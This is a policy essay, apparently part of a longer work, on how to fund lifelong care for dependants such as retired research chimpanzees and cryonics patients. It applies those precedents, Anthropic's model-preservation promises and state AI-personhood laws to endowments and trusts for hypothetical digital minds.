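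NIH had already imposed a moratorium in 1995 on breeding the chimpanzees it owned or supported, according to *Chimpanzee Management Program*, a page from NCRR, the NIH centre in charge of them. The committee wanted the moratorium to continue until at least 2001 and expected natural deaths to reduce the population by about 3% a year.

Each chimpanzee cost $15 to $30 a day to keep. At $20 a day, the roughly 1,000 animals the government supported cost $7.3 million a year. Some chimpanzees live into their fifties, and the committee cited estimates of $125,000 to $300,000 for one animal's lifetime.

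The committee recommended that the federal government own about 1,000 chimpanzees and guarantee their lifetime support. This wouldn't increase the government's yearly spending, since it was already paying for roughly that many through various budgets. The committee didn't want the money for retired animals to come from research budgets, and thought federal agencies, Congress, companies and charities should all contribute. It also opposed killing chimpanzees to control their numbers, but warned of a "train wreck" scenario in which managers ran out of space and money and had to do so.

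### Who pays for the federal sanctuary

Congress passed the Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance and Protection Act, or CHIMP Act, in 2000. It requires the government to provide lifetime care for chimpanzees that federal agencies used or bred for research and no longer need. It also forbids killing them unless it is in their best interests, according to a paper by the New England Anti-Vivisection Society. Private owners can ask the sanctuary system to take their chimpanzees, but NIH doesn't have to agree. Chimp Haven, a non-profit in Louisiana, has run the federal sanctuary since 2002, according to the CM Law Library Blog's *Federal Court Rules NIH in Violation of CHIMP Act* (2022).

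The government and private donors share the cost. NIH paid about $41 a day, or $15,000 a year, for each chimpanzee at the Chimp Haven sanctuary, and donors covered a quarter of the sanctuary's animal care costs. NIH paid about $57 a day for each chimpanzee still at a research centre in Bastrop, Texas. These figures come from The Texas Tribune and are probably too low by now. If NIH's $41 covered the other three quarters of Chimp Haven's costs, care there cost about $55 a day in total, nearly as much as in Bastrop, and most of the government's saving came from donors rather than cheaper care.

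Donors also gave more than $5.6 million for buildings to house chimpanzees from a laboratory in Alamogordo, New Mexico, according to KTBS's *Chimp Haven welcomes first of Alamogordo Primate Facility chimps* (2025). That is about $267,000 for each of the 21 that eventually arrived, though the buildings may outlast these animals.

Those chimpanzees moved only after a long dispute. NIH ended its support for chimpanzee research in 2015 and promised to retire all the chimpanzees it owned. In 2019 it decided to keep 44 of them at Alamogordo, mostly because they had conditions such as diabetes and heart disease or close bonds with other animals there. The Humane Society of the United States and other plaintiffs sued in 2021.

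In *Humane Society of the United States v. National Institutes of Health* (2022, animallaw.info), federal judge Lydia Kay Griggsby ruled against NIH on 13 December 2022. She held that NIH had no discretion to keep any surplus federal chimpanzees out of the sanctuary system, because the Act says that all of them "shall be accepted into the sanctuary system". She found NIH's concern for frail animals understandable, but said it should take the matter to Congress. She didn't order NIH to move the chimpanzees, because the plaintiffs hadn't made clear what remedy they wanted.

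Both sides had accepted that NIH didn't have to move a "moribund" animal. According to the Humane Society of the United States, NIH said after the ruling that all 26 chimpanzees left at Alamogordo were moribund. The Humane Society disputed this. In March 2024, an appeals court dismissed NIH's appeal at the agency's request (Humane Society Legislative Fund, 2024), so the ruling stands.

NIH reversed its decision that November, after the contractor at Alamogordo reported that many of the staff would soon retire and that replacements were hard to find. By April 2025 the laboratory was empty. One chimpanzee, Patricia, died during the transfer, apparently from the anaesthetic, according to KIOS's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025). In November 2026 NIH announced that it would start moving the last chimpanzees it owns, in Bastrop, early in 2027. There are 33 of them, according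 to VICE's *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring*.

The plaintiffs said that keeping the chimpanzees at Alamogordo cost taxpayers more than twice as much as Chimp Haven would have. That is plausible, since a laboratory needs guards, vets and buildings even when few animals remain. The last few digital minds on an obsolete kind of chip could become expensive for the same reason if they couldn't move to newer hardware, even as that hardware got cheaper, especially once the engineers who understood their software had retired.

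### The colony in Liberia

The New York Blood Center, a non-profit blood bank, began hepatitis research with a Liberian institute in 1974. *Chimpanzees Once Used for Vaccine Research Get Health Checks* (Asadu, 2026) reports that over about three decades, researchers there used more than 400 chimpanzees, many of them captured in the wild as infants. The work helped develop a hepatitis B vaccine. After the research ended in the mid-2000s, the centre kept the animals on islands with hardly any natural food and no fresh water, where they depended entirely on their keepers.

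In December 2005 the project's director, Alfred Prince, wrote that the New York Blood Center "recognizes its responsibility to provide an endowment" for the chimpanzees' lifetime care. The centre paid for their food and water for nearly ten years but never created the endowment. Gorman (2015) reported in *Chimpanzees in Liberia, Used in New York Blood Center Research* that the centre told the Liberian institute in January 2015 that its support would end on 5 March. Caring for the 66 remaining chimpanzees cost about $30,000 a month, or $15 a day each.

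A spokeswoman said the centre "never had any obligation for care for the chimps, contractual or otherwise", and that Prince had expressed only his own opinion, without authorisation. The Liberian government owned the animals. The centre said it had spent millions of dollars during years of fruitless talks with that government about its responsibilities. Liberia had begun arbitration against the centre.

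The institute couldn't afford to take over. Its keepers went on working without pay and fed the chimpanzees less food, and only every other day. An expert who visited for the Humane Society found animals without water because the supply system had broken down. The Humane Society had started paying for food and repairs as soon as the centre stopped.

Unlike many of the parents and creators discussed so far, the centre could easily have paid. PASA, an alliance of African primate sanctuaries, put the centre's assets at $450 million in *Abandoned Chimps in Liberia*. Keeping the chimpanzees cost $360,000 a year, less than a thousandth of that sum. Campaigners had no enforceable promise from the centre, so they targeted its reputation. Brian Hare, an anthropologist at Duke University, gathered more than 200,000 signatures on a petition, according to *Victory for Chimpanzees Retired from Medical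 Research* (2017). Private talks in 2016 failed. The centre would cover only a tiny share of the costs, according to the Jane Goodall Institute's *Letter from Jane* (2026), first published in 2016.

On 30 May 2017 the New York Blood Center and the Humane Society settled. The centre agreed to give the charity $6 million, and the charity took permanent responsibility for the animals. Hare (2017) told the petition's supporters that this was about half the estimated cost of the chimpanzees' lifetime care. The centre had denied two years earlier that it had any obligation to the chimpanzees, but in a joint statement on its website both organisations agreed that it "has now met its obligation" to them.

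The campaign therefore won about half the money without a court judgment. The arbitration may have helped, but the centre also had a lot to lose from bad publicity, because it relied on volunteer blood donors and had major corporate partners. A well-known AI company might give in to similar pressure, but an anonymous creator or a failed company has no reputation to lose. Chimpanzees also attract sympathy easily. People immediately understand a photograph of a thirsty animal on an island, but a server running a digital mind looks the same as any other, even when its host has slowed the mind almost to a standstill.

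Donors to the Humane Society paid most of the rest. At $30,000 a month, they would have spent about $800,000 before the settlement, and the other half of the lifetime cost was roughly another $6 million. The charity, now called Humane World for Animals, still runs the refuge and was giving the chimpanzees health checks in September 2026. Some of the chimpanzees could live into the 2050s.

A charity in this position is a weak negotiator. The Humane Society was never going to let the chimpanzees starve while it argued about money, so the centre could wait. Anyone who expects a charity to step in has less reason to provide for a dependant. If the charity does step in, it has less money for others. Charities also have to choose whom to help, and none could promise every abandoned digital mind the care that the Humane Society gave 66 famous chimpanzees.

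### How the breeding moratorium limited the cost

The government could afford to promise lifelong care for 1,000 chimpanzees because NIH had stopped adding to their number. The endowment formula, c/(r+g), also works for a shrinking population if g is the rate of decline. With a first-year cost of $7.3 million, a 2% return and a population falling by 3% a year, the government would have needed an endowment of about $146 million to care for the chimpanzees until the last one died. That is $146,000 per animal, which is within the range of lifetime costs that the committee cited.

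If new births had kept the population at 1,000, the sum would have been $365 million. If the population had grown by 2% a year or more, no finite sum would have been enough. At its peak, the breeding programme produced about ten live births a year for every 100 animals. With deaths at 3% a year, the population would have grown by about 7% a year and doubled in roughly a decade.

Even then, the government would have had years to react, because a female chimpanzee typically has her first infant at age 10 to 12 and almost always has one at a time. NIH also controlled the breeding and paid for the offspring, so it could stop the population growth itself. A government that supported abandoned digital minds would be paying for minds that private creators had chosen to make, and those creators could go on making more.

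The main objection to a public fund is that digital minds could copy themselves until the money ran out. Shulman and Bostrom apply this to a universal basic income, an equal payment from the state to everyone. If digital minds had as strong a claim to it as humans and could copy themselves quickly, the payments would soon have to shrink until humans couldn't live on them. If the state instead gave more to whoever benefited most from each dollar, nearly all the money would go to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. They conclude that a state could avoid these outcomes only by favouring humans, restricting the creation of digital minds, or both.

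Bostrom and Shulman expect that a safety net for digital minds would need limits on reproduction. Human welfare states have managed without such limits, partly because children arrive slowly and most grow up to pay taxes. A fund for digital minds left without funding would mostly support minds that can't earn enough to cover their running costs, and their number could rise within hours.

A bigger budget wouldn't solve the problem. At $2,000 per mind per year, a fund with $100 million a year could run 50,000 minds. If copying doubled the number of abandoned minds every day, starting from one, the fund would reach its limit within 16 days, and doubling the budget would delay this by one day. A chip shortage would slow the copying in practice, but the fund would then be competing for chips and pushing up their price.

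The creator wouldn't need much money either. At about $5.50 a day per mind, a creator with $60,000 could run nearly 11,000 minds for a day and then stop paying. If the state had promised to support every abandoned mind indefinitely, it would need about $180 million, even if running costs fell by 10% a year. The creator might make and abandon the minds because their day's work was worth more than $60,000, or because they wanted more minds to exist and the state to pay for them.

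Falling costs make a steady number of minds affordable. If running costs fall by 10% a year, the public bill shrinks as long as the number of supported minds grows by less than about 11% a year. The chimpanzee programme at its peak would have stayed below that limit, but a population of digital minds that anyone can double in an afternoon would exceed it unless somebody controls who may start a mind.

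A government could imitate the moratorium by closing the fund to new arrivals. It would support every mind that existed on a certain date and require a bond for any started later. The date should be no later than the day the government announces the plan, since creators would otherwise rush to start minds before the deadline. But closing the fund works only if hosts refuse to start minds without a bond. If somebody evades the rule, the new mind needs support as much as the older ones do, and turning it away would punish it for its creator's offence. The government would probably end up paying for it, so a promise not to support such minds wouldn't be fully credible.

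### Why public money is still worth having

Tax-funded care doesn't depend on the creator. Under the CHIMP Act, nobody has to find the researcher who first used a chimpanzee or check whether the researcher's laboratory still has money. A similar law could support digital minds whose creators are dead, bankrupt or anonymous from the first unpaid bill, and the state could later seek repayment from any creator who has money, as German offices do with parents.

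A statutory duty gives dependants a stronger claim than an appeal to their former user's conscience. Campaigners for the Alamogordo chimpanzees could cite the word "shall" in a statute, while those for the Liberian colony had only a sentence in a primatologists' bulletin. Enforcing the duty was still slow. The government first refused to move the Alamogordo animals and then resisted the ruling. Only 21 reached the sanctuary, fewer than half the number it had refused to move in 2019.

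The chimpanzees couldn't bring the case themselves, but the court let animal-welfare groups and people who had worked closely with chimpanzees bring it. A law for digital minds should specify who may sue the government on their behalf and set a deadline for the first payment. NIH kept feeding and caring for the Alamogordo chimpanzees during two years of litigation, but a host might switch off a digital mind within days if its bills went unpaid.

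### General taxes or a levy on the industry

Chimpanzee research had something close to an industry levy. Researchers paid fees of up to $66,000 to use an animal, and some facilities set aside part of the fee, sometimes called an "endowment", for its later care. The National Research Council found that high fees discouraged researchers from using chimpanzees. This left fewer researchers to cover the facilities' costs, so each had to pay more. The council's committee recommended abolishing the fees and having the government pay.

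Its reason was to encourage research, but the fees were also a flawed way to pay for care. Laboratories charged them when a researcher used a chimpanzee, years after somebody had decided to breed it, so the fees discouraged the use of animals that already existed and would need food anyway. A levy on customers who hire an existing digital mind would likewise discourage its use, which would reduce its earnings and make its creator more likely to abandon it. A levy on starting a mind would discourage only the creation of new dependants.

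Whether a levy is fairer than a tax depends on who benefited. The committee thought that research on chimpanzees benefited everyone. It contributed to vaccines, such as the one for hepatitis B, that protect the general public, so it seems reasonable for taxpayers to pay for the animals' care. The profits from digital minds would go mainly to the companies that made them, at least at first, which makes a levy on those companies fairer.

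A levy also gives creators a reason to watch one another. If the creator of 1,000 minds left $14.7 million unpaid, 30 million taxpayers would owe 49 cents each, and few of them would notice. Creators would pay far more attention to a levy of $770 on each endowed mind, as in the earlier example. They would probably press regulators to check endowments properly, and might report competitors who were cheating.

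A levy can stop raising money while those it supports still need it. NIH stopped supporting chimpanzee research in 2015, so it no longer has researchers of its own to charge, yet some of the animals may live for decades. A levy-based fund for digital minds would have the same problem if creators stopped making them, whereas taxes would continue.

A levy on each new mind could go into a fund that covers ordinary defaults, and the treasury could lend the fund money in a year when many creators failed at once. Later levies would repay the loan if the industry recovered. Otherwise, taxpayers would bear the loss. Donors could pay to run the minds faster than the basic speed, so a bad year for fundraising would slow a mind down without ending its life.

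## Prepaid care for cryonics patients and promises to keep retired AI models

When the blood bank stopped paying for its chimpanzees in Liberia, a charity took over. Many early cryonics patients had nobody to take over their care. Cryonics organisations store legally dead people, whom they call patients, at very low temperatures, usually in liquid nitrogen, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Nobody knows whether revival will be possible. Meanwhile, the patients need upkeep with no end date and can't earn money, complain or sue, and a digital mind in storage would be in the same position.

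### The vault at Chatsworth

In the 1960s and 1970s Robert Nelson, of the Cryonics Society of California, kept patients in a cemetery vault at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles. He relied on their relatives to go on paying for liquid nitrogen. His company, Cryonics Interment, went broke after five years and the supply stopped, according to Time's *The Rip Van Winkle Wrinkle*. In 1979 a lawyer for one patient's relatives led journalists into the vault. They found nine patients, all badly decomposed, according to Best, in *A History of Cryonics*. (Time put the number at "eight or so".)

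The relatives of three of the patients had paid a total of $31,294, or about $10,400 per patient. They sued Nelson and the funeral director, Joseph Klockgether. Best writes that Nelson had no money, but Klockgether could pay because he had liability insurance. The patients had already thawed, so the insurance could help only the relatives.

In New York in 1974, the health department told Curtis Henderson, who was maintaining three patients, to close his facility immediately or face a fine of $1,000 a day. The patients went back to their families. By Best's count, organisations froze 17 people between 1967 and 1973, and only one, Bedford, is still in liquid nitrogen.

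Relatives who pay for a cryonics patient's care can die, lose their jobs or lose interest, and the patient may need care for longer than any of them will live. A creator who pays a digital mind's running costs out of each year's income exposes the mind to the same risks.

### Alcor's Patient Care Trust

Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, requires applicants to guarantee a minimum sum before it approves their membership. Alcor receives the money when the member legally dies. It has divided that sum as follows, though the amounts may have changed.

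| Use of the money | Whole body | Neurocryopreservation (head or brain) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Care Trust | $115,000 | $25,000 |
| Cryopreservation | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Standby before death | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $80,000 |

The Patient Care Trust pays for long-term storage. Its agreement with Alcor sets a minimum investment goal: principal and income together should keep the patients in storage for as long as necessary. The trust pays Alcor as much income and principal as its care expenses require, rather than a fixed percentage each year, so it can run down its capital in a bad year. A separate Endowment Trust has a set rate, and distributes an average of 2% of its net assets to Alcor each year.

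At a 2% return after inflation and with constant costs, the endowment formula, c/(r+g), implies that $115,000 pays for $2,300 of care a year indefinitely, and $25,000 pays for $500. If storing a patient costs more than that, the trust needs better returns or money from newer members, since there is little reason to expect staff, buildings and liquid nitrogen to get cheaper as computing has. The $115,000 for a whole-body patient would also be enough for one mind in the earlier example, which needs $100,000 if its costs never fall.

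Alcor (2013) told existing members that they would have to meet its current funding minimums, and charged those who fell short additional dues. Princeton couldn't charge more for files it had already stored, and Alcor can't bill a patient who is already frozen. A regulator could ask a digital mind's creator for more money, as Alcor did with its members, but only while the creator is alive, solvent and within reach.

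### If costs fall more slowly

If running costs fall by 2% a year instead of 10%, each mind needs an endowment of $50,000 ($2,000 divided by 0.04), three times the earlier $16,700. Endowing all 1,000 minds would take $50 million, and the creator's $2 million would endow 40 of them instead of 120.

A creator who deposited $16,700 on the optimistic assumption would have funded the mind for only ten years. By then the creator might have died or spent the rest of their money, and it would be too late to create fewer minds.

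The return matters more when costs fall slowly, because the formula adds r and g together.

| Yearly fall in running costs | Return of 0% | Return of 2% | Return of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $16,700 | $14,300 |
| 2% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $33,300 |
| None | No finite sum | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If returns drop from 2% to zero, the required endowment rises by a fifth when costs fall by 10% a year, but doubles when costs fall by 2% a year. Fees have the same effect as lower returns. If a trustee charges 1% of the fund each year, a 2% return becomes 1%, and the endowment required when costs fall by 2% a year rises from $50,000 to $66,700.

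Even if returns are good on average, an early loss can ruin a fund. Suppose a mind has $50,000, its costs fall by 2% a year as expected, and its investments lose 20% in the first year. After paying $2,000 in running costs, the fund has $38,000 instead of the planned $49,000. Even if everything then goes to plan, the money runs out after 38 years.

A digital mind has an advantage over a frozen patient because a trustee could save money by running it more slowly, while Alcor can't save money by letting its patients warm up slightly. If computing makes up nearly all of the cost, running the mind at about 78% of its intended speed from then on would make the $38,000 last indefinitely. Any minimum speed set by the endowment duty should apply to trustees too.

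Starting with a reserve is safer than relying on costs to fall. One clause in the Patient Care Trust's agreement with Alcor applies when a year's investment income, excluding new contributions, is at least 30% more than that year's care expenses. A fund for a digital mind that costs $2,000 a year would need $130,000 to reach that level at a 2% return. If costs are assumed to fall by 10% a year, the formula gives about an eighth of that amount, because cheaper computing would make up for the missing income.

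Creators shouldn't have to set aside $130,000 for every mind if computing keeps getting cheaper, because most of the money would sit idle. But if a regulator assumes a 10% fall in prices and they fall more slowly, the money could run out and the mind could be shut down. A more sensible rule might assume a slower fall, perhaps 2%, and return some of the surplus to the creator after a decade of lower prices.

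A pooled trust would still need a reserve. If one mind's hardware fails, a trust with 1,000 minds can pay for repairs out of the common fund. But a rise in chip rents or a fall in the stock market affects all 1,000 at once.

### Trustees who have something to gain

The Patient Care Trust pays Alcor, so Alcor's managers could benefit if the trust paid too readily. Alcor later set up a second body, the Care Trust. According to the Care Trust's operating agreement with Alcor, the first trust transferred both money and a liability called the "Deferred Patient Care Reserve" to it. Transferring only the money would have left the first trust with the same obligation to patients and less money to meet it. Alcor's *Application for Recognition of Exemption*, a tax filing for the new trust, included a conflict-of-interest policy.

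The conflicts could be worse for digital minds. A hosting company that was also the trustee could overcharge the fund for its own machines. A developer could invest the endowment in its own shares, which would become worthless just as the developer stopped paying.

The trustee should be independent of both the creator and the host, and able to move the mind to a cheaper host. Any money left at the end could go to a pooled fund for other minds, so that the creator wouldn't profit from erasing this one. A trustee who earns a percentage of the fund would still have a reason to spend too little on the mind, which is another argument for requiring the host to run it at a minimum speed.

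### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has promised to store its old models. These may well not be digital minds. Anthropic is uncertain about their moral status, and also cites safety, research and users' attachment to particular models as reasons for the promise.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every later model it uses significantly in its own work, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anthropic calls preserving them "a small and low-cost first step".

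Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published later, makes an exception to the promise for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. Anthropic also says there that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

Anthropic hasn't promised to keep retired models running. It says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to their number. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, it retires models to make room for new ones, and requests to a retired model then fail. By mid-October 2026 it had retired 19 versions, normally after giving customers at least 60 days' notice.

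Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use the model, and others can ask for access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose it partly because users were fond of it and did not commit to doing the same for every model, so a digital mind that few people liked would need better protection.

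Keeping one mind running is also a different task from serving the public. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* argues that most of the expense is computing for millions of users, so starting an old model once a month would need a negligible amount of computing. Another commenter expected a monthly start to involve most of the costs of running the model full-time. Neither gives figures. The computing should certainly cost less for one user than for millions, but engineers would still have to keep old software working on new machines, and that cost doesn't fall when there are fewer users.

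Storage looks very cheap by comparison. If storing a mind costs $2 a year, or 0.1% of its running costs, and that cost falls by 2% a year, a $50 endowment would store it indefinitely. The creator in the example could store all 1,000 minds for $50,000. But how soon anyone can afford to restart a stored mind depends on the price of computing. Running costs would halve in less than seven years if they fell by 10% a year, but would take about 34 years to halve if they fell by 2% a year.

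Anthropic's promise also differs from Alcor's trust because Anthropic has announced no separate fund for storage. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would have first claim on its money. They might sell the weights, which could be among its most valuable assets, to a buyer who had not promised to keep them. Like the company guarantees that regulators might accept in place of a bond, the promise offers the least protection when the company fails. It is also unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic has the right to enforce it. A developer could make such a promise much stronger by giving copies of the weights and some money to an independent trustee, which would cost little because storage is so cheap.

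Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences about future models, though it doesn't commit to acting on those preferences. A digital mind's trustee could use a similar record, since nobody can ask a stored mind whether it would rather wait for cheaper hardware or run slowly now.

### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have passed or considered laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, which could stop a digital mind from owning its endowment. Some of the bills mention property.

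| State | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, then stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio | Bill active in mid-2026 |
| Missouri | Senate committee heard a bill in March 2026 |
| South Carolina, Washington | Bills listed as pending in June 2026 |

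Most of this comes from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The essay lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the bill had become law on 28 April, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. The essay may be out of date on other states too. Oklahoma's sponsor says he may bring back some of his ideas, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

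The wording varies by state. Tennessee excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" in its statutes. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under Ohio law, according to the state budget analyst's *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (Meeker, 2025). The bill was one of three on AI still active in Ohio in mid-2026, according to the tracker Ungovr. Missouri's bill would also bar AI from owning property, marrying or managing a company, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

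Many sponsors want to stop people from blaming software for their own actions. Missouri's bill would make the owner or user responsible for any harm an AI caused. A Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure that nobody escapes criminal responsibility by using AI (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). An endowment duty fits this aim quite well because it also makes people pay for what they create.

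Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They doubt that current systems are conscious, and think that any consciousness these systems did have wouldn't be the kind that personhood requires. They also recommend keeping humans in control. A fund run by a human trustee for a digital mind would fit that recommendation, since the mind would control no money.

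A bill that awaits Delaware's legislature in January 2027 would instead create a company that an AI could run without directors or employees, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The company could own property and go to court in its own name. A digital mind running such a company could pay its own host, but the company would still have an owner, who might want the money back. The pilot scheme would also expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

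The owner would have limited liability if it put in enough capital, but could lose that protection if it failed to keep the company adequately capitalised. If adequate capital had to cover the mind's future running costs, a developer could no longer avoid those costs by underfunding the company.

### Who could hold the endowment

A purpose trust holds money for a particular aim, such as maintaining a grave or looking after a horse. It has no beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, which an ordinary private trust must have. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have adopted, lets people create trusts for their animals, and an enforcer can be named in the trust's terms or appointed by a court. A charity could enforce a digital mind's trust in the same way.

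The trustee would own the money, so the mind wouldn't need to be a legal person. The trust's purpose could be to keep a particular program running at a particular speed, and a court could enforce that without deciding whether the program was conscious. This might work even in a state that had declared all AI nonsentient.

The main obstacle is that the model code's standard wording gives courts only 21 years to enforce most purpose trusts that aren't charitable or for an animal, though some states allow longer. If a mind were endowed with $50,000 and its costs fell by 2% a year, its fund would still hold about $32,700 after 21 years, but nobody could make the trustee spend it on the mind. Legislators who wanted to use purpose trusts would have to remove the limit for digital minds.

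A guardian, by contrast, manages money that belongs to the person under guardianship. Courts appoint guardians for children and for adults who can't manage their own affairs. If an AI is not a legal person and can't own property, a court can't appoint a guardian for it, and a guardian would have no property to manage. Yet a mind would still need someone to make a guardian's decisions, such as whether to move it to new hardware or store it for ten years. A purpose trust could name an adviser to make these decisions and require the adviser to consult the mind whenever it was running.

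A public trustee is a government office that holds and manages property for other people. It would suit minds whose creators have died or disappeared, because nobody would have to find a private trustee willing to take them. It could also manage thousands of small endowments together, which would keep fees down. But a government short of money might borrow from the endowments or cut the office's staff. The law should keep the endowments out of the government's budget and give an outside body, such as a charity, the right to sue if officials spend them on anything other than keeping the minds running.
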